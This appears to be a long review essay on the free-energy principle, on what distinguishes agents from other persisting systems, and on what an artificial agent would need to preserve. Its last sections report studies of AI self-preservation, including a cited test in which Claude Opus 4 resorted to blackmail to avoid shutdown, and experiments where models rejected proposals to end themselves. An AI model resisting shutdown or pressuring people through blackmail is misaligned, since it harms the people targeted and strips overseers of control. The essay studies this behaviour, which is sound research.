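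Describing the system by its paths solves the problem of the boundary's past. In the example with the leftover correlation of 0.2, someone who knew the boundary variable's whole history would find no correlation left. This works as long as no single boundary state responds to both sides, as one did in Pearson's flow. But the path theory doesn't distinguish living things from other things. Its clearest result is that things large enough for their random fluctuations to average out, living or not, always follow their most likely paths and so appear to minimise free energy.

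Friston and colleagues try to distinguish agents from other things within the path theory. They call a particle "strange" if its active states affect its internal states only through its senses. Such a particle looks as if it must infer its own actions, much as you might learn where your hand is by seeing and feeling it. They suggest that strange particles may be suitable for describing agents.

### Stones, pendulums and governors

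By 2022, Ramstead and Friston had dropped the contrast with snowflakes and solar systems. In *On Bayesian Mechanics*, they and their co-authors apply the free-energy principle even to stones, over a suitable timescale, and write that it has "nothing instructive to say" about what defines life. Friston and colleagues compare the principle to that of least action in physics, which describes motion in general and makes no falsifiable claim about how things behave.

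*On Bayesian Mechanics* presents this generality as an advantage, arguing that a principled line between living and nonliving things would imply a special life force. That doesn't follow, since physicists distinguish liquids from solids without supposing that liquids obey laws of their own. The paper also holds that anything that can be modeled as inferring really does perform an elementary kind of inference. According to Nave, free-energy theorists must either treat talk of goals as a convenient way of speaking or accept "mathematically-motivated animism".

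Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) made an earlier attempt to distinguish agents from other things that persist, in *The Markov blankets of life*. They start from Huygens's pendulum clocks, which hang from a shared beam. The beam is the blanket, since each clock affects the other only by moving it. Once the clocks swing in step, the state of one reveals the state of the other, so one can describe each as inferring the other's state. Kirchhoff and colleagues call this "mere active inference" and deny that it makes the clocks autonomous.

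In their view, the clocks lack "adaptive active inference". An adaptive system has a model of the future, compares what would happen under different actions, and picks the one with the lowest expected free energy. An animal that cannot swim stays back from a riverbank without having to fall in first, because its model makes being in the water improbable for creatures of its kind.

James Watt's centrifugal governor, which kept steam engines running at a steady speed, is a useful test of these distinctions. The engine spins a pair of weighted arms. If it speeds up, the arms swing outwards and close the steam valve, and if it slows down, they drop and open the valve. We can label the speed sensory, the arms internal, the valve active, and the engine and its load external. The arms then look as if they infer the load and act to prevent surprising speeds. The valve affects the arms only through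 the engine's speed, so the governor is also coupled in the way a strange particle is. Strictly, it fails the condition on circulating flow, because influence runs only one way round its loop. But an animal's eyes and muscles also form a one-way loop, so the condition can't exclude the governor without excluding the animal too.

The adaptive test excludes the governor, which never compares futures. However, an engineer could replace the governor with a controller that predicts the load and tries out valve settings in a model before choosing one, and that controller would pass. Some living things might fail the test. A bacterium swimming towards sugar compares the present concentration with that of a few seconds ago, which is much simpler than weighing imagined futures. Kirchhoff and colleagues themselves mention the sea squirt, which attaches itself to a suitable spot, digests its own brain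 and lives on. They present this as adaptive inference reaching its goal, which is a life so predictable that mere inference is enough.

They also say the clocks lack autonomy because each of their states depends only on the one before. This can't be what separates clocks from organisms, because Friston's equations for organisms have the same property. An animal's memory of the past is part of its present state.

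### Restoring the power

Nave looks for the difference between agents and other things that persist in what happens when their activity stops. Britain's Electricity Control Centre, near Reading, keeps the national grid at a steady 400 kilovolts. It monitors millions of sensors, forecasts demand and bad weather, and calls up reserves ahead of time, for instance by telling a power station in Wales to release water stored near a mountain top. It depends on its own success in a weak sense, since it runs on electricity and its backup generators would eventually fail. It anticipates changes and stays in its characteristic states, so it seems to pass the adaptive test.

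If the power fails, though, the centre's wires and transistors stay as they were, and it can start again when power returns. A bacterium's enzymes and membrane are unstable and last only because its metabolism keeps repairing and replacing them. A bacterium that loses its supply of energy and matter falls apart irreparably. This is precariousness, the condition of a system whose parts would break down without the activity they make possible.

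Precariousness alone would count a candle flame as an agent, because the flame needs its own heat to melt and vaporise more wax. Requiring processes to keep one another going would not be enough either, because the water cycle would qualify. Rain feeds rivers, rivers feed the sea, and the sea supplies the vapour for more rain. Nave therefore requires closure of constraints, an idea developed by the theorists Maël Montévil, Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, in which the structures that channel energy rebuild one another through the resulting work. A bacterium meets this requirement because its membrane holds its enzymes together, and the enzymes make new membrane and new enzymes. A flame does not, because it burns its wick without making another. A hurricane is harder to exclude, because its ring of rising air channels the energy that keeps the ring going. The criterion excludes it only if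 closure requires more than one self-sustaining structure.

Nave returned to these questions in the book *A Drive to Survive* (2025). The comparison between the control centre and the bacterium is weak because laboratories can freeze bacteria at −80 °C for years and then revive them. Nave could answer that the cold halts decay as well as repair. But the control centre's equipment also decays, over decades, and the centre lasts because engineers replace it. The better contrast is therefore that the bacterium rebuilds itself and the control centre does not.

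Nave concludes that only a system of this kind can truly have its own existence as a goal. This is a good reason to think that a bacterium has something at stake and the control centre doesn't. It is a weaker reason to call the bacterium an agent, since a liver cell also rebuilds its own parts, and few people would call that an agent.

The tests sort the examples differently:

| | Keeps to a few states | Compares possible futures | Breaks down without its own activity | Rebuilds its own constraints |
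|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone, pendulums or governor | Yes | No | No | No |
| Candle flame | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Control centre | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, require agents, at least biological ones, both to rebuild themselves and to anticipate. They call a system autonomous if it regenerates its own constraints, and goal-directed if its activity tends to keep it viable. Such a system is an agent if it also adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen, using an organisation it produces itself. They add a stronger condition, open-endedness, for systems that can change what counts as viable for them. On this view, the control centre is not an agent because engineers supply and maintain its organisation, and a liver cell would qualify only if it anticipates.

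In their theory, constraints act, wear out and regrow at different speeds, so a snapshot cannot reveal whether a system maintains itself. They represent an organism as a network of probabilities that changes with its history, which partly answers Di Paolo and colleagues' objection to fixed steady states. They keep Markov blankets and active inference as modelling tools, but don't use them to decide what counts as an agent. They point out that pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all have steady-state descriptions, but that these descriptions cannot show which of these things produce their own boundaries. They propose testing this by disturbing a system and checking whether it regenerates its constraints and prepares for what is coming. Their list of signs to look for is provisional.

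## What an artificial agent would have to preserve

Ramstead and colleagues' 2018 answer to Schrödinger is about living things, and its main text proposes nothing about machines. Later writers disagree about what an artificial agent would have to preserve, and some don't require it to preserve anything. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, including Friston, take this view in *Active Inference* (2026). They count a system as an agent if it acts on its own beliefs and desires, if its actions follow rationally from its model of the world, and if an observer can trace those actions to its internal states. Their example is a program in a simple maze, which has preferences about cheese and electric shocks but doesn't need any about its own survival.

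Other proposals link agency, or something close to it, to upkeep, but they differ on what would count as failure and on who or what does the upkeep.

### Internal needs

An animal keeps its temperature and blood sugar within bounds, and a program can do something similar. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated agent with three competing needs, which it meets by finding resources in a virtual world. Separate software simulates the agent's body and surroundings, sends it limited signals about both, and receives its actions. The agent must infer how urgent each need is and decide which to attend to. It cannot combine the needs into one score, because eating does not relieve a shortage of air.

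Solms and colleagues predict that the agent would keep returning to a place whose signals used to accompany relief, even after the relief had stopped, much as zebrafish return to where they received a drug. They report no results. They also argue that such an agent could have feelings, but this argument depends on a contested theory of consciousness.

In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) put an agent on a grid of 36 squares, two with food and two with water. Its food and water reserves fell by one level at each step, and the episode ended if either reached zero. Its air ran down while it was on water. One version of the agent received readings of its needs that were each right 65 per cent of the time. A second version's readings were 90 per cent accurate for the need it believed most urgent and about 57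 per cent accurate for the rest. The second version survived 41 per cent of its 60-step episodes, against 20 per cent for the first. A third version, which got its most accurate reading on the least urgent need, did worse than either.

In *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) then made lack of oxygen fatal too and lengthened the episodes to 120 steps. When all its readings were equally accurate, the agent survived for 56 per cent of an episode on average. More accurate readings of the most urgent need raised this to 83 per cent, and adding a stronger preference for food when hungry and for water when thirsty raised it to 94 per cent. The stronger preferences alone gave 67 per cent, but that gain over 56 per cent could be due to chance. On 72 further layouts, the stronger preferences helped by about 8 percentage points on average, but not on the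 difficult layouts where the researchers had predicted a benefit.

So the agent can balance conflicting needs, but its "survival" is a programmed variable. The researchers changed a rule to make suffocation, which was harmless in the first experiment, fatal in the second. In the first experiment, each agent played 100 episodes in a row, starting each with its body fully replenished and keeping what it had learned before its last "death". Hunger also doesn't impair the agent's planning. According to Solms and colleagues, even the simulated body lies outside the agent's Markov blanket, so the body that perishes is something the agent looks after.

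They nevertheless write that a mistaken agent "moves toward its own oblivion", while conceding that it is "not so different" from one that learns a computer game. They add, correctly, that evolution programmed animals too. But an animal that ignores its hunger can starve, and its brain dies with it. The agent here only has to hold a few counters above zero, while the researchers keep it running.

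### Habits that sustain themselves

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, want artificial agents that are the source of their own goals. A designer cannot list in advance everything that might matter in an open-ended situation. An organism doesn't need such a list, because things matter to it according to how they affect its survival. But engineers have found it difficult to build a robot that produces and maintains its own body, so Kiverstein and colleagues take up Ezequiel Di Paolo's suggestion to build robots with self-sustaining patterns of behaviour.

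A robot without a metabolism could still have a habit to preserve, such as a learned habit of circling a lamp. Each lap would strengthen the connections that produce the next lap, and the connections would fade if the robot stopped. It would fail if the habit died out, even if the robot were undamaged. This resembles closure of constraints, because the laps rebuild the connections that guide them.

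In software, though, a connection keeps its strength until a programmer writes a rule that weakens it. The habit's precariousness may therefore be as artificial as the foraging agent's hunger. A habit can also sustain itself at the expense of everything else, as smoking does, and the robot might circle its lamp until the battery died. Kiverstein and colleagues partly address this by also requiring the agent to avoid situations that would end its viability. They suggest modelling this as adaptive active inference and point to a simulated bacterium that learned to swim towards food in this way. But the requirement would lead the robot to save its battery only if "viability" covers the battery and not just the habit. They acknowledge that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet built the formal models their proposal needs.

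### Bodies that can perish

In *Mortal Computation*, Ororbia and Friston (2023) treat the hardware as what an artificial agent would have to preserve. They call ordinary software "immortal" because anyone can copy it to another machine and run it there. In a mortal computer, what the system has learned depends on one particular piece of hardware and disappears when that hardware fails.

Part of their case concerns energy. In an ordinary computer, moving data between the processor and separate memory chips takes nearly 100 times as much power as calculating with it. A chip that calculates inside its own memory saves most of the power used to move data. They also argue that an agent's intelligent behaviour is inseparable from its persisting in surroundings that could destroy it.

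The paper is a review and an argument, with no experiment to test it. Saving energy by calculating in memory doesn't require a mortal computer, because an engineer could still back up the contents, unless the learned values worked only with the quirks of one chip. Being mortal also doesn't make a machine preserve itself. A diary that exists in only one copy is mortal in this sense, but it can't protect itself from a fire. Ororbia and Friston want machines that also maintain themselves. A mortal computer without that ability depends on technicians as much as an immortal one does.

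*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) defines the risk more exactly. An agent is vulnerable to the extent that its surroundings can alter its sensors, its means of acting or its decision-making in ways that bring its end closer. It is mortal if it can enter a state in which it can no longer act and from which no outside reset rescues it. By these definitions, the foraging agent is not mortal, because it restarts after every death, and it is barely vulnerable, because hunger leaves its planner intact. A simulation could make an agent more vulnerable by blurring its vision as damage accumulates or weakening its motors as energy runs low. The proposal therefore depends less on a physical body than the paper's title suggests, but it does require the agent's own machinery to be part of the world that can harm it.

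Christov-Moore and colleagues expect such agents to learn models that work in unfamiliar situations, and to care for others whose survival affects their own. They have not tested this experimentally, and a simulation they cite is partly evidence against it. In the simulation, two agents each had to meet their own needs, but this shared vulnerability did not lead an agent to help its partner, even when it could observe the partner's condition. Agents helped only when the designers made the partner's needs part of the agent's own drive.

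### Records and commitments

An agent built on a language model has no hunger and no single body. In *Predictive Minds* (2023), Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov argued that language models fitted active inference except that they lacked a tight loop between acting and perceiving. A model's text affected the world, but those effects fed back mainly when developers trained its successor, about once a year. They expected commercial pressure to tighten the loop.

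The feedback loop between action and observation has closed within individual tasks. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes agents that call software tools, operate computers, and control robots and laboratory instruments, then observe the result and use it to choose the next step. The agents' software also keeps records so that they can resume an interrupted job. This feedback reaches the model as text it reads, whereas Kulveit and colleagues had mainly expected it to come through training.

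Two recent papers address what makes such an agent the same one over time, without relying on the free-energy principle. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) defines the agent as an identity record, a memory and a body of code, and treats the language model, server and chat application as replaceable. Zhao and Zhao moved one established agent from a laptop to a desktop computer and back, then from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, and finally from Slack to Telegram. Its identity record, memory, code version and 22 old task numbers all survived. In a supervised test, five other agents switched to a different model and back while working on a small sum. All five finished it, as did five agents that did not switch.

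This is good evidence that records and unfinished work can survive a change of model. Zhao and Zhao acknowledge that it doesn't show the agent behaves the same afterwards. They define failure as losing the records or letting two copies both act as the original. The software runs the checks, but people authorise the move and control the passwords.

An agent's records may be intact and still have no effect on its decisions. In *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (2026) consider an agent with a name, a role and a constraint such as protecting privacy. If the name is in the model's input at one step, the role at the next and the constraint at a third, the agent can answer questions about each correctly but never makes a decision with all three in force. Perrier and Bennett propose two scores, the share of periods in which every commitment is active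 at some point and the share in which all are active at the same moment. An agent could score 1.0 on the first and 0.4 on the second. Their contribution is a set of definitions and proofs, which implies that an agent can fail to preserve itself even when all its files are safe.

### Stopped, copied and restarted

Suppose an assistant runs on a laptop using language model A. Its files contain its name, its memories, a rule against sharing its user's medical data, and a half-finished job. The user stops it, copies the files to a server and restarts it there on model B.

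| What must be preserved | Has it survived? |
|---|---|
| Internal needs | The assistant has none. A foraging agent's reserves would survive, because they don't fall while the program is off. |
| Self-sustaining habits | No. They ended when the activity stopped, though similar ones might form on model B. |
| A perishable body | No, if the computation depended on that laptop. If the copy works just as well, the computation was never mortal. |
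| Identity record, memory and code | Yes, provided that the user authorised the move and the laptop copy stays off. |
| Commitments in force together | Only if the rule about medical data reaches model B whenever it makes a relevant decision. |

If the user now restarts the laptop copy, two assistants have the same name and memories. Zhao and Zhao would say that only the authorised one continues the original, and that the other is a replica or, if it diverges, a new agent. This settles which of them may send the user's emails, but it is an administrative answer. *The Artificial Self* argues that the boundary of an AI's identity can be drawn coherently in several ways, including around the running instance, the model or the persona. This problem doesn't arise for a trout, because its body, habits and memories all end together.

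### Whether a machine would resist being switched off

The free-energy principle describes even a stone as minimising free energy, though a stone does nothing to avoid being broken. Describing a machine in the same way therefore gives no reason to expect it to protect itself. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (De Vries, 2026) accepts that systems can be described as if they minimised free energy, and separately recommends that engineers build robots that actually calculate and minimise it. The designers of such a robot still choose its preferences, which need not include continued existence.

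Many machines also persist because people look after them. A reader of *Decomposing Agency* (owencb, 2024, on the forum LessWrong) suggested that a thing is agent-like to the degree that it persists without help when its surroundings disturb it. Others conclude that systems kept running by people need not minimise free energy, and that they are tools, not agents. Taken literally, the claim about free energy conflicts with recent versions of the free-energy principle, which cover stones. But a machine that others maintain does not need a drive to maintain itself.

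Such a machine could still do harm. A recommendation system that tried to hold its users' attention steady might manipulate them without having its own survival as a goal. An AI that copied and improved itself without human help would differ because it would have to maintain itself.

Giving an agent a need doesn't automatically give it a motive to resist shutdown either. The foraging agent prefers to be well fed, but its model of the world contains no off switch, so it has no reason to avoid being switched off. A robot that had learned that it can't recharge while switched off might have a reason. Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown, but they argue that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may be easier to correct. They offer no experiment comparing the two kinds of agent.

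An agent can also have a motive to preserve itself without any built-in need to do so. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) similarly attributes the resistance to deactivation seen in tests to agents pursuing goals with tools and an awareness of their situation. *Existential Indifference* (2026) instead suggests that models probably reproduce the self-preservation found in human writing. It cites a test in which Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs when it had no ethical way to prevent its shutdown. If Chin is right, resistance should fade when shutdown no longer threatens the agent's task, but it may persist if it comes from human writing.

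*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out a gap in the argument from goals. Staying on may help an agent achieve one goal without helping it achieve its goals overall. A robot that wants to fetch coffee but cares more about obeying its owner does best by switching off when told to. Whether an agent has a motive to resist shutdown therefore depends on what else it values and how much.

What an artificial agent would have to preserve may also depend on what it takes itself to be. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained separate versions of five open-weight models to say that "I" refers to the model's weights (its learned parameters), the running process, the model family, its goal or its preferences. Although the training answers expressed no wish to survive, each version became more likely to reject a proposal to end the thing it identified with.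 The increase was 52 percentage points for the process, 45 for the weights and 8 for the goal.

In another scenario, a maintainer proposed to shut the model down and give its work to a replacement. Models that identified with their weights approved 74 per cent of the time if the replacement was identical and 18 per cent if it was unrelated. For models that identified with the running process, the figures were 11 and 5 per cent respectively. This suggests that the assistant on the laptop would object to the move if it identified with its process, and would mostly accept it if it identified with its goals. If it identified with its weights, it would object if someone then deleted every copy of model A. The questions were hypothetical and multiple-choice, so they measured stated preferences and not what the models would do with real access to a server. Still, models stated a preference to persist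 that nobody had trained them to have.

Designers could try to remove the preference for survival. Wilson and colleagues argue that, as agents explore more on their own, people will have to control them through their preferences more than through outside restrictions. *Existential Indifference* proposes a system that places no value on its own survival and cannot treat its own existence as a variable when it reasons about how to reach a goal. This would block the argument about the coffee, but an assistant that couldn't take its own absence into account would have trouble handing over a half-finished job before a planned shutdown.
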